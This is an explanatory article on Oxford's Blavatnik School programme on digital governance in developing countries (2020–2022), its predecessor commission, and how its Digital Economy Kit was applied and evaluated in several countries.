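# Digital Pathways at Oxford: the Blavatnik School's programme on digital governance in developing countries, 2020–2022

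## What was Digital Pathways at Oxford, and where did it come from?

Digital Pathways at Oxford was a research and advisory programme on how low- and middle-income countries can govern digital technology. It ran from January 2020 to March 2022 at the University of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. The School gave its aim as inclusive growth, which in this literature means growth that brings better jobs and livelihoods, above all to people in poverty. Its staff and outside academics published research on subjects including tax, trade, competition and cybersecurity, and the staff also helped governments plan national digital strategies.

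Much of the thinking behind the programme, and several of its people, came from the Pathways for Prosperity Commission on Technology and Inclusive Development (the Pathways Commission), an earlier body at the same school.

### The Pathways Commission

The Commission began on 25 January 2018 with a panel discussion at iHub, a centre for technology start-ups in Nairobi. Its three co-chairs were Melinda Gates of the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, the Indonesian finance minister Sri Mulyani Indrawati, and Strive Masiyiwa, founder of the African telecoms group Econet. Its launch notice, the Pathways for Prosperity Commission's *New Global Commission to Examine How Emerging Technologies Can Benefit the Poorest* (2018), named the economists Stefan Dercon and Benno Ndulu as academic directors. Dercon had been chief economist of Britain's aid ministry, and Ndulu had just finished ten years as governor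 of Tanzania's central bank. The Blavatnik School of Government founded and managed the Commission, and the Gates Foundation paid for it.

Global commissions of this kind are common. Ndulu, Stuart and colleagues (2023) concede in *Driving Digital Transformation*, their book about the work with governments that followed, that the mix of politicians, donors, academics and business people was a slight cliché. They thought the membership was unusual, though, because most of the commissioners had never sat on such a body. The commissioners included the founders of the Indonesian ride-hailing company Go-Jek and of Tala, which lends to people without a credit history through a phone app.

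In 2018, most discussion of technology and poor countries was about robots taking jobs. The estimates people cited were based on a method published in 2013 by the economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne for estimating how many existing jobs consist of tasks that machines could technically do. Variations on this method produced estimates that 9% to 47% of jobs were at high risk in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and up to two-thirds in developing countries. The Pathways for Prosperity Commission's first report, *Charting Pathways for Inclusive Growth* (2018), was largely a critique of these estimates.

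Part of the objection was that firms may not automate a task even when a machine can do it, because wages are low or because they lack power or skilled technicians. The forecasts also held output fixed. If automation makes cloth cheaper, people buy more cloth, and the mill may end up with as many workers as before. The forecasts also left out the jobs that appear elsewhere in the economy when some are lost. By the Commission's figures, spreadsheet software eliminated 400,000 jobs for bookkeepers and accounting clerks in the United States and created 600,000 for accountants who dealt more with customers. Across 123 countries, output per hour had no visible relation to the share of people in work.

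These are fair criticisms of the forecasts, but they don't show that poor countries have little to fear. The spreadsheet case is American, and a comparison across countries at one moment doesn't show what happens during the years in which an industry sheds its workers. The Commission acknowledged how bad such years can be, noting that labourers' living standards fell for the first 60 years of the Industrial Revolution while the income of the top 5% more than doubled. It objected to the forecasts because a large, frightening percentage left ministers with nothing they could act on, a result it called policy paralysis.

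The attack on the forecasts hardly addresses another worry, that very poor countries have few factory jobs to lose but automation may mean new factories never arrive. The Pathways for Prosperity Commission granted much of this in its final report, *The Digital Roadmap* (2019). China and its neighbours had grown rich by using cheap labour to make simple goods for export. That route was closing, because firms would probably automate many or most such jobs instead of moving them somewhere cheaper. Even if the factories did move, absorbing the growth in Africa's labour force between 2010 and 2030 would take most or all of the roughly 234 million manufacturing jobs in China, India and Bangladesh combined. The Commission's optimism therefore depended on whether there were other routes to prosperity.

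### Five pathways and a roadmap

Its answer started from the idea that technology makes an economy grow by lowering one or more of three costs: the cost of producing things, the cost of exchanging them (transport, payment, finding a buyer), and the cost of networking and organisation, meaning what it takes for people to work together and pick up one another's ideas. The spinning jenny cut production costs, the shipping container cut exchange costs, and video calls cut the cost of networking and organisation. Ndulu and colleagues later defined digital transformation as the restructuring of a whole economy by using digital technology to lower these costs. Many ministries understood the phrase to mean putting government services online, which is a much smaller undertaking.

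The Commission then sketched five pathways to growth. One was in agriculture, where better data, seeds and logistics would raise yields. Because most farm tasks are hard to automate, food would also hold its price while automated goods got cheaper, which would benefit farmers. In manufacturing, cheap communication would let firms place more complex steps of production in poorer countries, where both skilled and unskilled labour cost less. In the informal economy, which accounts for over 80% of employment in some regions, mobile money and ride-hailing platforms would connect smallholders, casual labourers and petty traders to customers and, in time, to formal firms and social protection. The Commission also hoped that digital platforms and better logistics could connect a country's domestic economy closely enough to provide some of the usual benefits of exporting, such as competition and exposure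 to new ideas.

The remaining pathway, trade in services, had the most evidence behind it. Business process outsourcing, in which a firm hires another company, often abroad, to do its back-office or customer-service work, was already a large industry. In the Philippines, according to Ndulu and colleagues, its exports tripled in the ten years to 2018, by which time it employed 1.3 million people and earned a third of the country's export income. The Commission expected artificial intelligence to take over simple call-centre work, but thought jobs that need judgement, empathy or creativity, such as graphic design and remote counselling, would be safer. It wrote this before ChatGPT existed, and later AI casts more doubt on this assumption than on any other in the five pathways.

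The Commission presented the pathways as possibilities and did not forecast how many jobs each might create. It warned that there would be few shortcuts for countries without stable government, electricity and schools. Two further reports followed, *Digital Lives* on internet access and *Positive Disruption* on health and education. *The Digital Roadmap* then set out what governments should do in November 2019, with five priorities broken down into 26 recommendations.

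The first priority was a national digital compact, a shared political understanding between government, business and civil society about where the country was heading and who would bear the costs. The Pathways for Prosperity Commission wanted economic and planning ministries involved, because a technical agency with a narrow mandate could not settle trade-offs of that size. The second was to put people at the centre, through training, protection from harm online, and support for those who lose out. The third, "build the digital essentials", covered electricity and internet connections as well as digital identity, payment systems and investment capital.

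The fourth priority was to reach everyone. According to the Commission, about 80% of people in developing countries lived within range of a mobile internet signal, but only 30% had ever used the internet. More masts would not close that gap, but cheaper pricing models might, along with products designed for poor users and efforts to change the social norms that keep women offline. The fifth priority was to govern technology for the future by using digital tools in public administration, writing rules that regulators can revise as they learn, and coordinating with other developing countries, since rich states dominate the bodies that set global standards.

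To publicise all this, the Commission returned to Nairobi and launched a ten-step Digital Manifesto, which the Blavatnik School of Government said would put countries "firmly in the driving seat". The Commission wrote in *The Digital Roadmap* that its analysis had shifted the international conversation from alarm to constructive debate. Four years later, Ndulu and colleagues were more cautious, saying its impact was difficult to estimate, partly because policymakers already wanted growth and knew they had to engage with digital technology.

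### From the Commission to the programme

The Pathways for Prosperity Commission left many questions about governance open. It recommended that every government set up a system of data governance, the rules and institutions that decide who may collect, share, move and use data, while acknowledging that no single blueprint for one existed. It also asked donors to support new regulatory solutions built for developing countries, an admission that these were lacking. The co-chairs wrote in their foreword that the report was not the last word on how such countries should govern technology. When the Commission wound up in January 2020, it named new approaches to governing digital technologies as one of the biggest gaps its report had identified, and announced that a research agenda on them would take shape at Digital Pathways at Oxford.

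The programme also inherited the Digital Economy Kit, a process by which a country assesses its digital readiness, holds a dialogue among officials, firms and civil society, and drafts a short list of priorities. The Commission had already piloted the kit in Ethiopia, Mongolia and South Africa, although the School counts all three among the countries where the programme completed the process.

The School divided the research into three workstreams. One covered the national and international economic regulation that would let the most people gain from digital technology without stifling new businesses. Much of this work was on digital trade, including Britain's. Another covered public services and inclusive growth, with projects on measuring digital inclusion, on gender norms, and on technology that might motivate children to learn. The third, on trust and cybersecurity, covered how governments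 could reduce cyber risks and build confidence in digital systems, with projects on schools and governments.

The pandemic arrived within weeks of the programme's start and shaped its early work. The first two programme papers listed in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Digital, Cyber and AI*, from April and May 2020, were on education and on cash transfers during COVID-19. At least fifteen more followed, the last dated 1 April 2022. (The list also files two of the Commission's 2018 reports under both the Commission and the programme, although the programme did not yet exist.) Some contributors came from outside Oxford. For instance, the Mandela Institute at Wits University in Johannesburg accepted an invitation to write about privacy regulation in the context of the pandemic.

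Elizabeth Stuart led the programme as executive director. She had held the same post at the Commission, and before that had run a research programme on growth, poverty and inequality at the Overseas Development Institute, a London think tank. The Partnering Initiative's profile *Elizabeth Stuart* described Digital Pathways as a research, policy and teaching programme. Colleagues from the Commission's secretariat, including Toby Phillips, Beatriz Kira and Tebello Qhotsokoane, wrote several of the programme's papers. Stuart is now the founding executive director of the What Works Hub for Global Education, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Elizabeth Stuart*.

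Ndulu stayed on as senior adviser, the title the Blavatnik School of Government gives him in its dedication of an executive course to his memory. He died in February 2021. His co-authors kept his name first on the cover of *Driving Digital Transformation*, which calls him the intellectual architect and chief drafter of the Kit. As central bank governor, he had insisted that interest on customers' mobile-money balances go to the customers, most of them ordinary citizens and informal workers, rather than to the phone companies' charity projects. His paper with two colleagues on taxation and digital transformation in sub-Saharan Africa came out the month after his death.

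The programme's funding is harder to trace. The Blavatnik School of Government lists five partners: the philanthropic investor Omidyar Network, the UN's Economic and Social Commission for Asia and the Pacific (ESCAP), Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, the Dutch ministry for foreign trade and development cooperation, and one listed only as "EdTech". This is probably EdTech Hub, a research partnership on technology in schooling in poorer countries, which would fit the programme's work on education. Some of the ties were older than the programme, since the Dutch minister, Sigrid Kaag, had been one of the commissioners. The School does not say which partners gave money or for what, and its account of the programme includes no budget or reason for the closure. The only payment on record from near the programme's end is for the 2023 book, whose authors the German government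 funded through its development agency, GIZ.

The Blavatnik School's main home for digital and AI policy is now the Oxford Programme for Cyber and Technology Policy, which the School announced on 10 February 2025. Its first project, which has funding from Open Philanthropy, examines how governments and AI companies can protect advanced AI systems from theft. The School traces the new programme to earlier cyber initiatives and does not mention Digital Pathways. It does say that the Oxford Digital Public Infrastructure Research Lab, which Dercon co-directs, extends the work of both the Commission and Digital Pathways. According to the School, the lab studies shared digital systems for identity, payments and data exchange, beginning with Ethiopia's digital ID.

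## How did the Digital Economy Kit help a government plan a digital strategy?

The Kit was a method for turning a general wish to "go digital" into a short list of priorities. A local team ran the assessment and the dialogue, then wrote up the list as a strategy primer, which the government could develop into official policy. According to Ndulu and colleagues, the process took six to nine months and cost a low six-figure sum in dollars. It also required time from about six people in Oxford. The first version was only seven slides long so that overstretched officials could use it. The January 2020 version, the Pathways for Prosperity Commission's *The Digital Economy Kit* (2020), drew on the three pilots and ran to more than a hundred pages, many of them lists of questions.

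### Assessment

The designers assumed that most countries already had useful data, but that it was spread across agencies. The local team's job was to collect it, fill the gaps with interviews, and compare the country with others or with its own past. The work covered four pillars.

| Pillar | What it covered | A sample question | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Electricity, phone and internet networks, shared digital systems | What share of households, firms and public bodies has reliable electricity? | Regulators' data, censuses |
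| People | Skills of users, technology providers and officials; labour markets; social protection | Who lacks digital skills, and are the gaps growing? | Exam results, surveys of employers |
| Finances | What households, firms and governments can afford | How do the prices of devices and data compare with incomes? | Household surveys, price data from the Alliance for Affordable Internet |
| Policy and regulation | Competition, tax, intellectual property, data standards, cybersecurity and data protection | Can existing rules cope with new digital businesses? | Legislation, interviews with regulators, firms and consumers |

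Infrastructure included cables and power lines, but also a "soft" layer, now usually called digital public infrastructure: digital identity, payments, online government services, and the interfaces through which one organisation's software can request data from another's. A small firm can't afford to build its own way of verifying customers or taking payments, but it can build on shared components if somebody supplies them, as India does with IndiaStack. The components also have to connect. Lesotho's identity and payment systems didn't, and the prime minister's economic adviser, Emmanuel Maluke Leteté, gave this as a reason for backing the Kit. Dominant firms resist connection to keep rivals out, but innovators also need some profit from what they build, so Ndulu and colleagues did not conclude that governments should always force systems to connect. The local team had to judge the balance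 in each country.

The commissioners had little appetite for a common position between American laissez-faire and European consumer protection, so the Commission published no major report on governance. But the officials the Oxford team met were desperate for answers on it, and the team included a policy and regulation pillar in the Kit, "flying under the radar of the Commission's formal scrutiny", as Ndulu and colleagues put it.

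After the South African pilot, the team decided that statistics alone would not start a useful discussion. It added a section on what digital technology might do for sectors such as farming, and linked this to the priorities in a country's existing development plans.

The assessment could change officials' minds even when it used existing figures. Bangladesh had opened more than 5,000 digital centres where people, including those in poor rural areas, could get government services online. Anir Chowdhury, policy adviser at a2i, the government's digital agency, used to tell people that the country had already achieved digital inclusion and that he didn't want to hear about it again. He called the data in the assessment a wake-up call. It showed that only 25% of Bangladeshis used the internet by 2020.

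### Dialogue

Digital reform leaves some people worse off. Taxi drivers have to compete with ride-hailing apps and banks with mobile money, while privacy campaigners worry about economies that rely on personal data. The Oxford team wanted people to argue about these issues before a strategy was written, while plans could still change. Participants were to agree on a vision, cut the findings to a shortlist, name the risks and commit to supporting the result. Some of the Pathways for Prosperity Commission's prompts were pointed, such as which existing programmes the government should retire and whether local entrepreneurs lack money or projects worth funding.

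Countries could run the dialogue as they liked. The Ethiopian team held about 30 one-to-one meetings and then three workshops. The South African team ran three workshops on new industries and two on internet access and skills, usually with a civil society or industry group helping to choose the guests.

The Commission presented all this as a way to reach the national digital compact that *The Digital Roadmap* had called for. Ndulu and colleagues later thought the report had probably been wrong to suggest a compact. One commissioner had objected at the time that countries can take useful, coordinated action without a plan that the whole of society owns, but the Oxford team overruled the objection. The team had a smaller ambition for the dialogues, hoping that most participants would find something in the outcome worth supporting and would keep pressing for it after the project ended.

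### The strategy primer

A primer had to contain a summary of the assessment, a national vision with measurable objectives, and a set of actions. The drafters were to say which objective each action served and who would be accountable for it. They were also to acknowledge conflicts, such as subsidies for high-tech industry that might take money from poor schools. The Pathways for Prosperity Commission asked for a rough account of costs and risks, but not precise budgets or staffing. This made a primer quicker to produce but postponed the hardest negotiation.

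The name "primer" reflected a limit on the team's role. In *Lessons from implementing the Digital Economy Kit*, Phillips, Qhotsokoane and colleagues (2021) argued that only a national government should write its country's strategic plans. They thought officials would carry out a strategy only if it felt like their own, and so accepted less polished documents. According to Ndulu and colleagues, one country's primer included an almost meaningless digital literacy target for political reasons.

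### Choosing where to work, and with whom

Work began only if three conditions were met. Senior people in the country had to want the process. It needed a champion near the top of government, ideally a vice-president or cabinet secretary, who could settle disputes between ministries. It also had to come at a time when a digital strategy had a better chance of getting a budget, such as the first months of a new administration or the drafting of a national plan. Work did not go ahead in Botswana or Nigeria, where the interested officials worked in a single ministry or below national level, or in Burkina Faso, where the presidency expressed only weak interest through an intermediary.

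Governments did not always ask for the Kit unprompted. The team promoted it at international meetings and through Ndulu's network of central bank governors, and in Malawi and Lesotho it approached the governor first. The choice of country therefore depended partly on personal connections. Ndulu and colleagues concede that in Malawi they put good connections ahead of political analysis, which would have shown that success was unlikely. Waiting for governments to ask also risked missing those that most needed the Kit. Shanta Devarajan, an economist who served as a commissioner, pointed out that such countries, Guinea-Bissau for example, might not have the capacity to recognise their need.

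Next, the Oxford team needed a local partner with both analysts and political contacts. Genesis Analytics, an economics consultancy, had both in South Africa. In Ethiopia, the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change had trusted staff inside ministries but no analytical economists, so the team hired an outside consultant. In Malawi, the team found no local organisation with the right skills and used Genesis, which had no office there. An official at Malawi's National Planning Commission, the government partner in the work, said its staff had to explain a lot about the country to the consultants.

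The last choice was whether to set up a steering committee. The idea came from the South African pilot, where Genesis proposed a board of business leaders and senior officials who were unlikely to attend a workshop but could use their connections to help the project. Bangladesh did without one because the planning and finance ministries would not have accepted a committee led by the technology ministry. A retired cabinet secretary and the head of the digital agency used their influence informally instead.

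Once work began, the local partner did the analysis and built a network of supporters. The government supplied the champion, officials' time and data, and brought in other ministries. Staff in Oxford advised on method, passed on lessons from other countries and commented on drafts, a role that Phillips and colleagues describe as "light-touch". Donors funded the work, and their local offices helped to find partners and data, but the team tried to keep them from setting the agenda. In one country, which the 2023 book does not name, a donor pushed so hard that the team discussed returning its money.

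Oxford itself had a good deal of influence because it appointed the local partners. In one country, the partner came to treat the work as a product for Oxford and paid too little attention to domestic politics. Ndulu and colleagues write that governments would ideally have hired the partners themselves, but the team had not wanted to give governments more paperwork.

### Mongolia, from first call to primer

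Mongolia went through the process in 2019. Its local partner, Access Solutions, was led by Bolor-Erdene Battsengel, a former Blavatnik School student who approached Oxford herself and then spent two weeks trying to get the cabinet secretary on the phone. The prime minister had reasons to be interested: he wanted an economy less dependent on mining, a global company was asking about a data centre, and he thought digital records would help against corruption because they would be harder to manipulate than paper ones.

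The cabinet secretary, Oyun-Erdene Luvsannamsrai, became the champion and used his rank to settle disputes between ministries. Mongolia had no formal steering committee, but the IT director of the Cabinet Office and the chair of the Communications and Information Technology Authority were closely involved. Even so, the Authority refused to share its data with Access Solutions.

One serious gap concerned the ger districts, the semi-formal settlements around Ulaanbaatar named after the felt tents many residents live in. Over a quarter of the country's people live there, many of them poor. Access Solutions ran small surveys on electricity prices, phone coverage and internet access. The samples weren't representative, but they gave some idea of how conditions there differed from the national averages. The team also looked at whether a digital economy could reduce air pollution, a major worry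 in the capital, by cutting travel and the country's reliance on mining.

Five workshops followed, on skills, finance, regulation, identity and payment systems, and the cost of getting online. Battsengel called the sessions "co-creation, not debate" and insisted that participants draw up plans they could act on, such as one to make mobile data affordable for people below the poverty line.

During the dialogue, a representative of a slum district described patchy service and disconnected residents. Phillips and colleagues report that phone company executives and government leaders had not known about this because official statistics had obscured it, and that officials had not considered it a priority. Phillips and colleagues don't say which recommendation, if any, resulted from the exchange. The Pathways for Prosperity Commission quotes a ger-district representative, Mrs Erdenesuren, who may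 be the same person. She said that 80% of requests for community support from semi-nomadic people were about loans to buy internet devices.

Access Solutions started drafting its primer only after its workshops were over, whereas the Ethiopian and South African teams had begun sketching priorities before their dialogues. The primer set out a vision of technology that would improve daily life for all Mongolians and narrow the gap between central Ulaanbaatar and the remote areas and ger districts. Its recommendations included an ethical norm for the use of data. The prime minister took part in a national conference held to publicise the work and turn attention to implementation. The primer went straight into the formal legislative process.

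### How the Kit compared with other diagnostics

Governments could choose from many similar exercises. The UN's trade agency, UNCTAD, assessed countries' readiness for e-commerce, and the UN Capital Development Fund had a digital economy scorecard. The World Bank's digital economy diagnostic was the closest to the Kit and covered much the same topics. Bank staff aimed to finish it in three to six months and sometimes met local stakeholders. In three of the seven countries that used the Kit, the Bank carried out its diagnostic at around the same time.

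The main difference, according to Ndulu and colleagues, was that the Kit was for the government's own planning, while the Bank was looking for projects to finance. The Bank did share what it learned with governments. But they cite a 2020 article by Nagy Hanna, which found that the Bank had made only modest progress in linking its diagnostics to countries' own development strategies. They also cite the Bank's internal evaluators, who found that the diagnostics did not deal adequately with poverty and inclusion. When the Bank proposed working together in one country, the Oxford team declined, partly to stay out of any wrangling between the Bank and its client.

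This is one team's view of a competitor, but some officials with other options agreed. Ethiopia's technology ministry had already commissioned a consulting firm to study e-commerce and other topics. Myriam Said, the lead official on the Kit, still wanted the Kit because it covered the whole economy and was designed to find quick wins. Chowdhury had expected something complicated from Oxford and was pleasantly surprised. He noted that Bangladesh's 2016 technology policy had 343 action items in no order of priority.

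It is unclear how much of the Kit's appeal came from its design. Governments had to contribute little beyond their officials' time, and Ndulu and colleagues attribute much of the willingness to try it to trust in Ndulu himself. Governments might have been less receptive to another team with the same document.

### Difficulties along the way

Good data were hard to get everywhere. Surveys were out of date, phone companies were often unwilling to share figures, and in some places anyone who could use a mobile phone counted as digitally literate. The teams settled for data that were good enough for the next decision and relied heavily on interviews. In Bangladesh, one researcher offered to join busy interviewees on their 6 a.m. jog. In the unnamed country, the local partner dialled random phone numbers and surveyed 1,281 people and 826 firms. For comparison, Ndulu and colleagues point out that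 the World Bank's survey of financial access covers only about a thousand people per country. But a telephone survey misses people without telephones, who are an important group in a study of digital exclusion.

Figures also caused disputes. In the same country, the minister for digitalisation was in a turf war with the president's digital adviser. Phone companies told the local partner that the ministry had not authorised them to share data. When the partner used international figures instead, the ministry rejected the draft as out of date. The adviser gave assurances that the numbers were only a baseline, but after long negotiations the partner could publish only a diluted version. Officials in another country disliked a comparison with a neighbour that was doing better on some measures, but it stayed in because a member of the local team with a long career in government reassured them.

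Elites tended to dominate the dialogues. Local teams had a strong incentive to please the ministers and chief executives who sponsored the work, and Phillips and colleagues say that some made only a minor effort to hear from anyone else. The Oxford team pressed them to do more. Mark Schoeman of Genesis said that the primers would have been weaker on inclusion without this pressure, and that his firm could have done more. The pressure conflicts somewhat with the principle that countries should decide for themselves. Ndulu and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders "forced the issue" to some extent where governments had little interest in inclusion.

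Some organisations that spoke for workers did not represent the people who stood to gain. South African trade unions mainly protected their members' existing jobs, and business process outsourcing, one of the country's most promising sources of new work, had no union representation. The unions joined the process only after the dialogue.

Many governments left everything digital to one technical agency, whose leaders engaged closely only with matters inside their mandate. Ideas outside it, such as automating factories or creating online marketplaces, could drop out of the discussion. The Oxford team therefore brought in presidencies and planning ministries. In South Africa some division heads also joined the dialogues, because ministers' support was of little use if the managers below them didn't understand the plan.

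There was also a risk that a primer would cover too much without setting priorities. The Pathways for Prosperity Commission had warned against writing a "shopping list" and advised drafters to put their actions in sequence. Some of the more academic local partners could describe a country's connectivity in detail but struggled to explain what it meant for economic strategy. The team asked for a clear argument in each document, and some partners used future scenarios or case studies to provide one. Even so, Phillips and colleagues reported in January 2021 that no government had yet been able to carry out every part of its primer at once, and that officials had to choose again among the priorities.

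## What happened in the countries that used the Kit?

Most of the evidence on results comes from the book by Ndulu and colleagues. Three of its four authors had worked on the Kit. The book draws on a survey and 32 interviews, mostly with people who had taken part, and on national plans and strategies. Nobody had planned an evaluation or settled in advance what would count as success. The authors call their account "semi-detached". They say the Kit contributed to some reforms, but they don't claim it caused any.

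The Oxford team tried to work only where senior people already wanted digital reform and the timing was good. These countries would probably have made some progress anyway, and there is no comparison group to show how much. More interviews would therefore not have established how much of the progress the Kit caused.

The book gives the dates below. The last column shows how things stood when the authors finished writing in 2022.

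| Country | Kit process | Primer published | Position in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mongolia | April–September 2019 | September 2019 | Platform for online public services in use |
| South Africa | January–October 2019 | January 2020 | Ideas taken up in a plan for outsourcing jobs |
| Ethiopia | July 2019–February 2020 | June 2020 | National strategy in force |
| Unnamed country | August 2019–February 2021 | March 2021 | Ministry had drafted its own strategy |
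| Malawi | February–September 2020 | January 2021 | Waiting for cabinet approval |
| Bangladesh | March 2020–January 2021 | March 2021 | Progress on online services, little on digital firms |
| Lesotho | April–December 2021 | December 2021 | Cabinet approval in June 2022 |

The Mongolian and South African processes took place under the Pathways for Prosperity Commission. Two others began under the Commission and finished under the programme. The programme oversaw the whole process only in Malawi, Bangladesh and Lesotho. The Commission's web page *Completed Kits*, which the School kept updating after the Commission closed, lists eight countries. The book covers seven, leaving out Indonesia because the Kit there dealt only with digital skills. The book also withholds one country's name to allow a frank account of its politics.

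By 2022 no government had carried out all of its primer. Ndulu and colleagues offer three political explanations for the differences between countries. The first is bureaucratic politics, the tendency of ministries and officials to protect their powers, careers and independence. The second is interest groups, which can push for a reform as well as block it. The third is the elite bargain, the understanding among a country's powerful groups about who controls and shares its resources. This bargain may give those groups little reason to want long-term growth.

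This framework did not explicitly guide the Kit's design, and the paper acknowledges that readers may see it as theorising after the event. With three explanations to choose from, one will nearly always fit any of the seven countries. The explanations are more useful for understanding how each case unfolded than for predicting the next one.

### Rivalries inside government

Ethiopia's strategy nearly failed because of the central bank. Myriam Said, who led the Kit process for the government, had checked the draft with officials across the ministries, but the informal network behind it did not extend to the National Bank of Ethiopia. As the strategy neared approval, the bank drafted a law to let only banks offer digital payments, with up to five years in prison for offenders. Digital payments were a main element of the strategy, and phone companies and technology firms are key providers of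 them elsewhere in East Africa.

The draft law got as far as the Council of Ministers before Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed intervened. He was keen on financial technology and had recently visited Ant Group, the Chinese payments company. He told the bank to find a way of managing the risks instead, and the final version let non-banks into the market. (Elsewhere in the book, the authors credit the finance ministry with stopping the ban.)

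The Government of Ethiopia published the strategy as *Digital Ethiopia 2025*, with a foreword by Abiy. But work on it risked stalling in the Ministry of Innovation and Technology, which had little authority over other ministries. Eight months after publication, Said and the Tony Blair Institute held a "refresher meeting" for officials whose attention had moved to other projects and the worsening security situation. They then divided the strategy into four parts with separate owners, including the central bank for payments and the trade ministry for e-commerce. Said had moved to the prime minister's office, where she could put more pressure on ministries. The technology ministry kept the lead in name so that nobody lost face.

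In one unnamed country, the ministry for digitalisation published a strategy in 2016, and the president then appointed a digital adviser whose responsibilities overlapped with the minister's. The adviser adopted the Kit. The minister co-chaired its steering committee, but the ministry all but ignored the primer. The adviser proposed a meeting of the whole government to get the recommendations carried out. He expected that support from ministries such as planning and agriculture would make the primer hard to block. Nothing happened for several months, so he arranged the meeting through the president's office. Meanwhile, the ministry drafted its own update of the national strategy.

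The Oxford team had relied on a foreign donor's advice and did not know about the rivalry. Ndulu and colleagues ask whether the Kit made the rivalry worse. It may well have, since it gave the adviser a project in an area the minister regarded as his own responsibility.

Officials could also delay a strategy when they weren't feuding. In one country the finance minister was enthusiastic, but an official at a meeting in his ministry said the strategy would not be implemented until everybody had electricity. Phillips and colleagues describe a ministry that was eager to help but took more than a year to understand and plan the changes it needed to make.

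### Industries that wanted reform

In South Africa, outsourcing companies stood to gain from the primer, and their industry association had joined the process well before the workshops. It continued to work with Genesis Analytics, the trade department and Harambee, a social enterprise that trains unemployed young people. Together they produced a plan for 100,000 outsourcing jobs by 2023 and 500,000 by 2030, with one in five going to excluded young people. Ndulu and colleagues say this doubles the previous ambition, but the earlier target they cite is 50,000 new jobs by 2030, a tenth of the new one.

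The plan needed some luck. Genesis had first fed its analysis into a national masterplan for the digital economy, which was dropped when the minister responsible for it left. A second masterplan, for outsourcing, depended on the trade minister, Ebrahim Patel, who worried that digital work might be a modern sweatshop. At the launch he spoke first about factory floors and his hopes of making a new BMW in South Africa, and then, with conviction, about the jobs outsourcing could create for young people. Mark Schoeman of Genesis, who was listening, thought he recognised the primer's language.

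But the industry was already growing before the Kit arrived, and the partners already knew one another. It employed 255,000 people by the time of the book, after the pandemic had increased demand for digital services. The Kit may have helped an existing alliance set more ambitious goals, but the book cannot establish how many of those jobs would have existed without it.

There was also at least partial progress on two of the primer's other proposals, releasing radio spectrum and lowering the price of mobile data. The Kit was again one influence among several. A popular campaign, #DataMustFall, had been fighting high data prices since 2016. According to Phillips and colleagues, the programme itself funded a project with phone companies and the government on new ways to price data.

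During the pandemic, the president set aside 100 billion rand, about $6 billion, to create jobs, and his office asked the South African team how digital projects might fit in. Public bodies had to spend the money within the financial year or risk trouble with the Treasury, so the team spent much of its time asking broadband companies how much they could realistically use in that time. It had little information on what poor households would pay for a connection, so it used their spending on mobile data and satellite television as a rough guide. It proposed a pilot before any national scheme.

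Thirteen of the 23 recommendations in Bangladesh's primer were about helping digital businesses, for example by making the country a recognised location for outsourced work. A year later, more public services had gone online, but the government had done little for digital firms. The local partner blamed a lack of private-sector leadership. Bangladesh had many digital companies, but most were too small or unsophisticated to compete abroad, and they had no powerful association to lobby for them. The garment industry had used its association to win subsidies and trade finance.

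The government did put some of the primer into practice for small firms, creating a digital identity for businesses to make it easier for them to get finance, find markets and train staff. Anir Chowdhury, the government adviser involved, also said that the Kit had taught him to prioritise. When he received a post-pandemic paper with more than a hundred recommendations, he insisted on cutting them to a handful.

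The contrast with South Africa is plausible, although the two countries differ in many other ways. A strong lobby is also not always good for the public. Ndulu and colleagues point out that companies championing a digital strategy early may hope for tax breaks, privileged access to officials and barriers against newcomers.

### Elites with something to lose

In Malawi the project lost its sponsors. Judges annulled the 2019 presidential election, and Lazarus Chakwera won the new vote in 2020. The finance minister and the central bank governor, who had backed the Kit, lost their posts and later faced allegations of fraud and corruption. The head of the National Planning Commission stayed on and completed the primer, but a cabinet committee had still not approved it in 2022. The information ministry had insisted that it should present the document instead of the planning commission.

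That last dispute looks like bureaucratic politics, but Ndulu and colleagues see a deeper cause. They think powerful people in Malawi were happy for consultations and strategies to go ahead but had little interest in the long-term results. This fits the country's record of corruption and weak growth. But the stalled primer is part of their evidence for this explanation, so it can't also confirm it. And just before the book went to press, the education ministry picked up the primer and began circulating it within government.

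Mongolia's elite also stood to lose from the primer's proposal to put all public services online by 2025 through a platform called e-Mongolia. The proposal threatened the income of some local officials, who took payments to issue or speed up documents. A business licence might require a large bribe, good connections or both.

The platform opened in October 2020 with 181 services. By then Bolor-Erdene Battsengel, the primer's main author, was running the government's communications authority. She was 27 and the first woman in the job, and the older men in the cabinet did not welcome her advice. Her position improved in January 2021, when protests brought down the government and Oyun-Erdene, the Kit's champion, became prime minister. He announced that any ministry or agency that fell behind on digitising services would face inspection under his anti-corruption campaign. He later created a digital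 ministry and appointed Battsengel its state secretary.

Ndulu and colleagues present the threat of inspection as a method other countries might copy. The threat can't explain the first 181 services, because the platform had opened three months before it, but it may have helped with later ones. The reform also depended heavily on a few people. Battsengel had to resign shortly before the book came out, and blamed "organized misinformation and cyberbullying".

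Lesotho was the last country to finish and, early on, one of the more promising. The cabinet approved the primer in June 2022, and parts of it appeared in the national budget. A member of the World Bank's team for the country said the primer had influenced the Bank's thinking and helped the government tell donors what it wanted. As a result, the Bank's new lending programme gave more weight to digital skills in the public sector. This evidence is stronger than most in the book because it comes from someone who worked for the lender, not the project. The government still had very limited capacity to carry out the plan.

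### How much was due to the Kit?

Phillips and colleagues had been much more confident in January 2021, when they wrote in a paper funded by British aid that the Kit had led to "significant impact" and "rapid impacts". Their main evidence was that governments had adopted its ideas: Ethiopia had published a strategy, large parts of the South African recommendations had gone into the president's jobs plan, and Malawi's next five-year plan would draw on the primer. They said that Ethiopia went from first discussion to approval in under six months, but by the book's dates, almost a year passed between the start of the process and publication. They also wrote that broad support in Malawi had made the strategy robust to changes of personnel, but a year later the cabinet had yet to act on it.

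Elizabeth Stuart co-wrote both the paper and the book, so the change in tone probably reflects what she and her co-authors saw between publication and 2022 rather than a disagreement between rival camps. Ndulu and colleagues admit that the team gave too little thought to carrying out the primers, which they call a "design error". The Kit document contained almost nothing about what should follow a primer. The team had assumed that a good process would leave enough committed people to take over, and as outsiders they were wary of interfering in domestic decisions.

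The South African pilot had shown, before the new policies had budgets or staff, that the Kit needed another stage of support, but the team did not change the method. The team did help in some places. In Ethiopia, for instance, it helped ministries turn reforms into projects that donors could fund, and the programme commissioned advice on a fund for start-ups. The paper describes such help as piecemeal.

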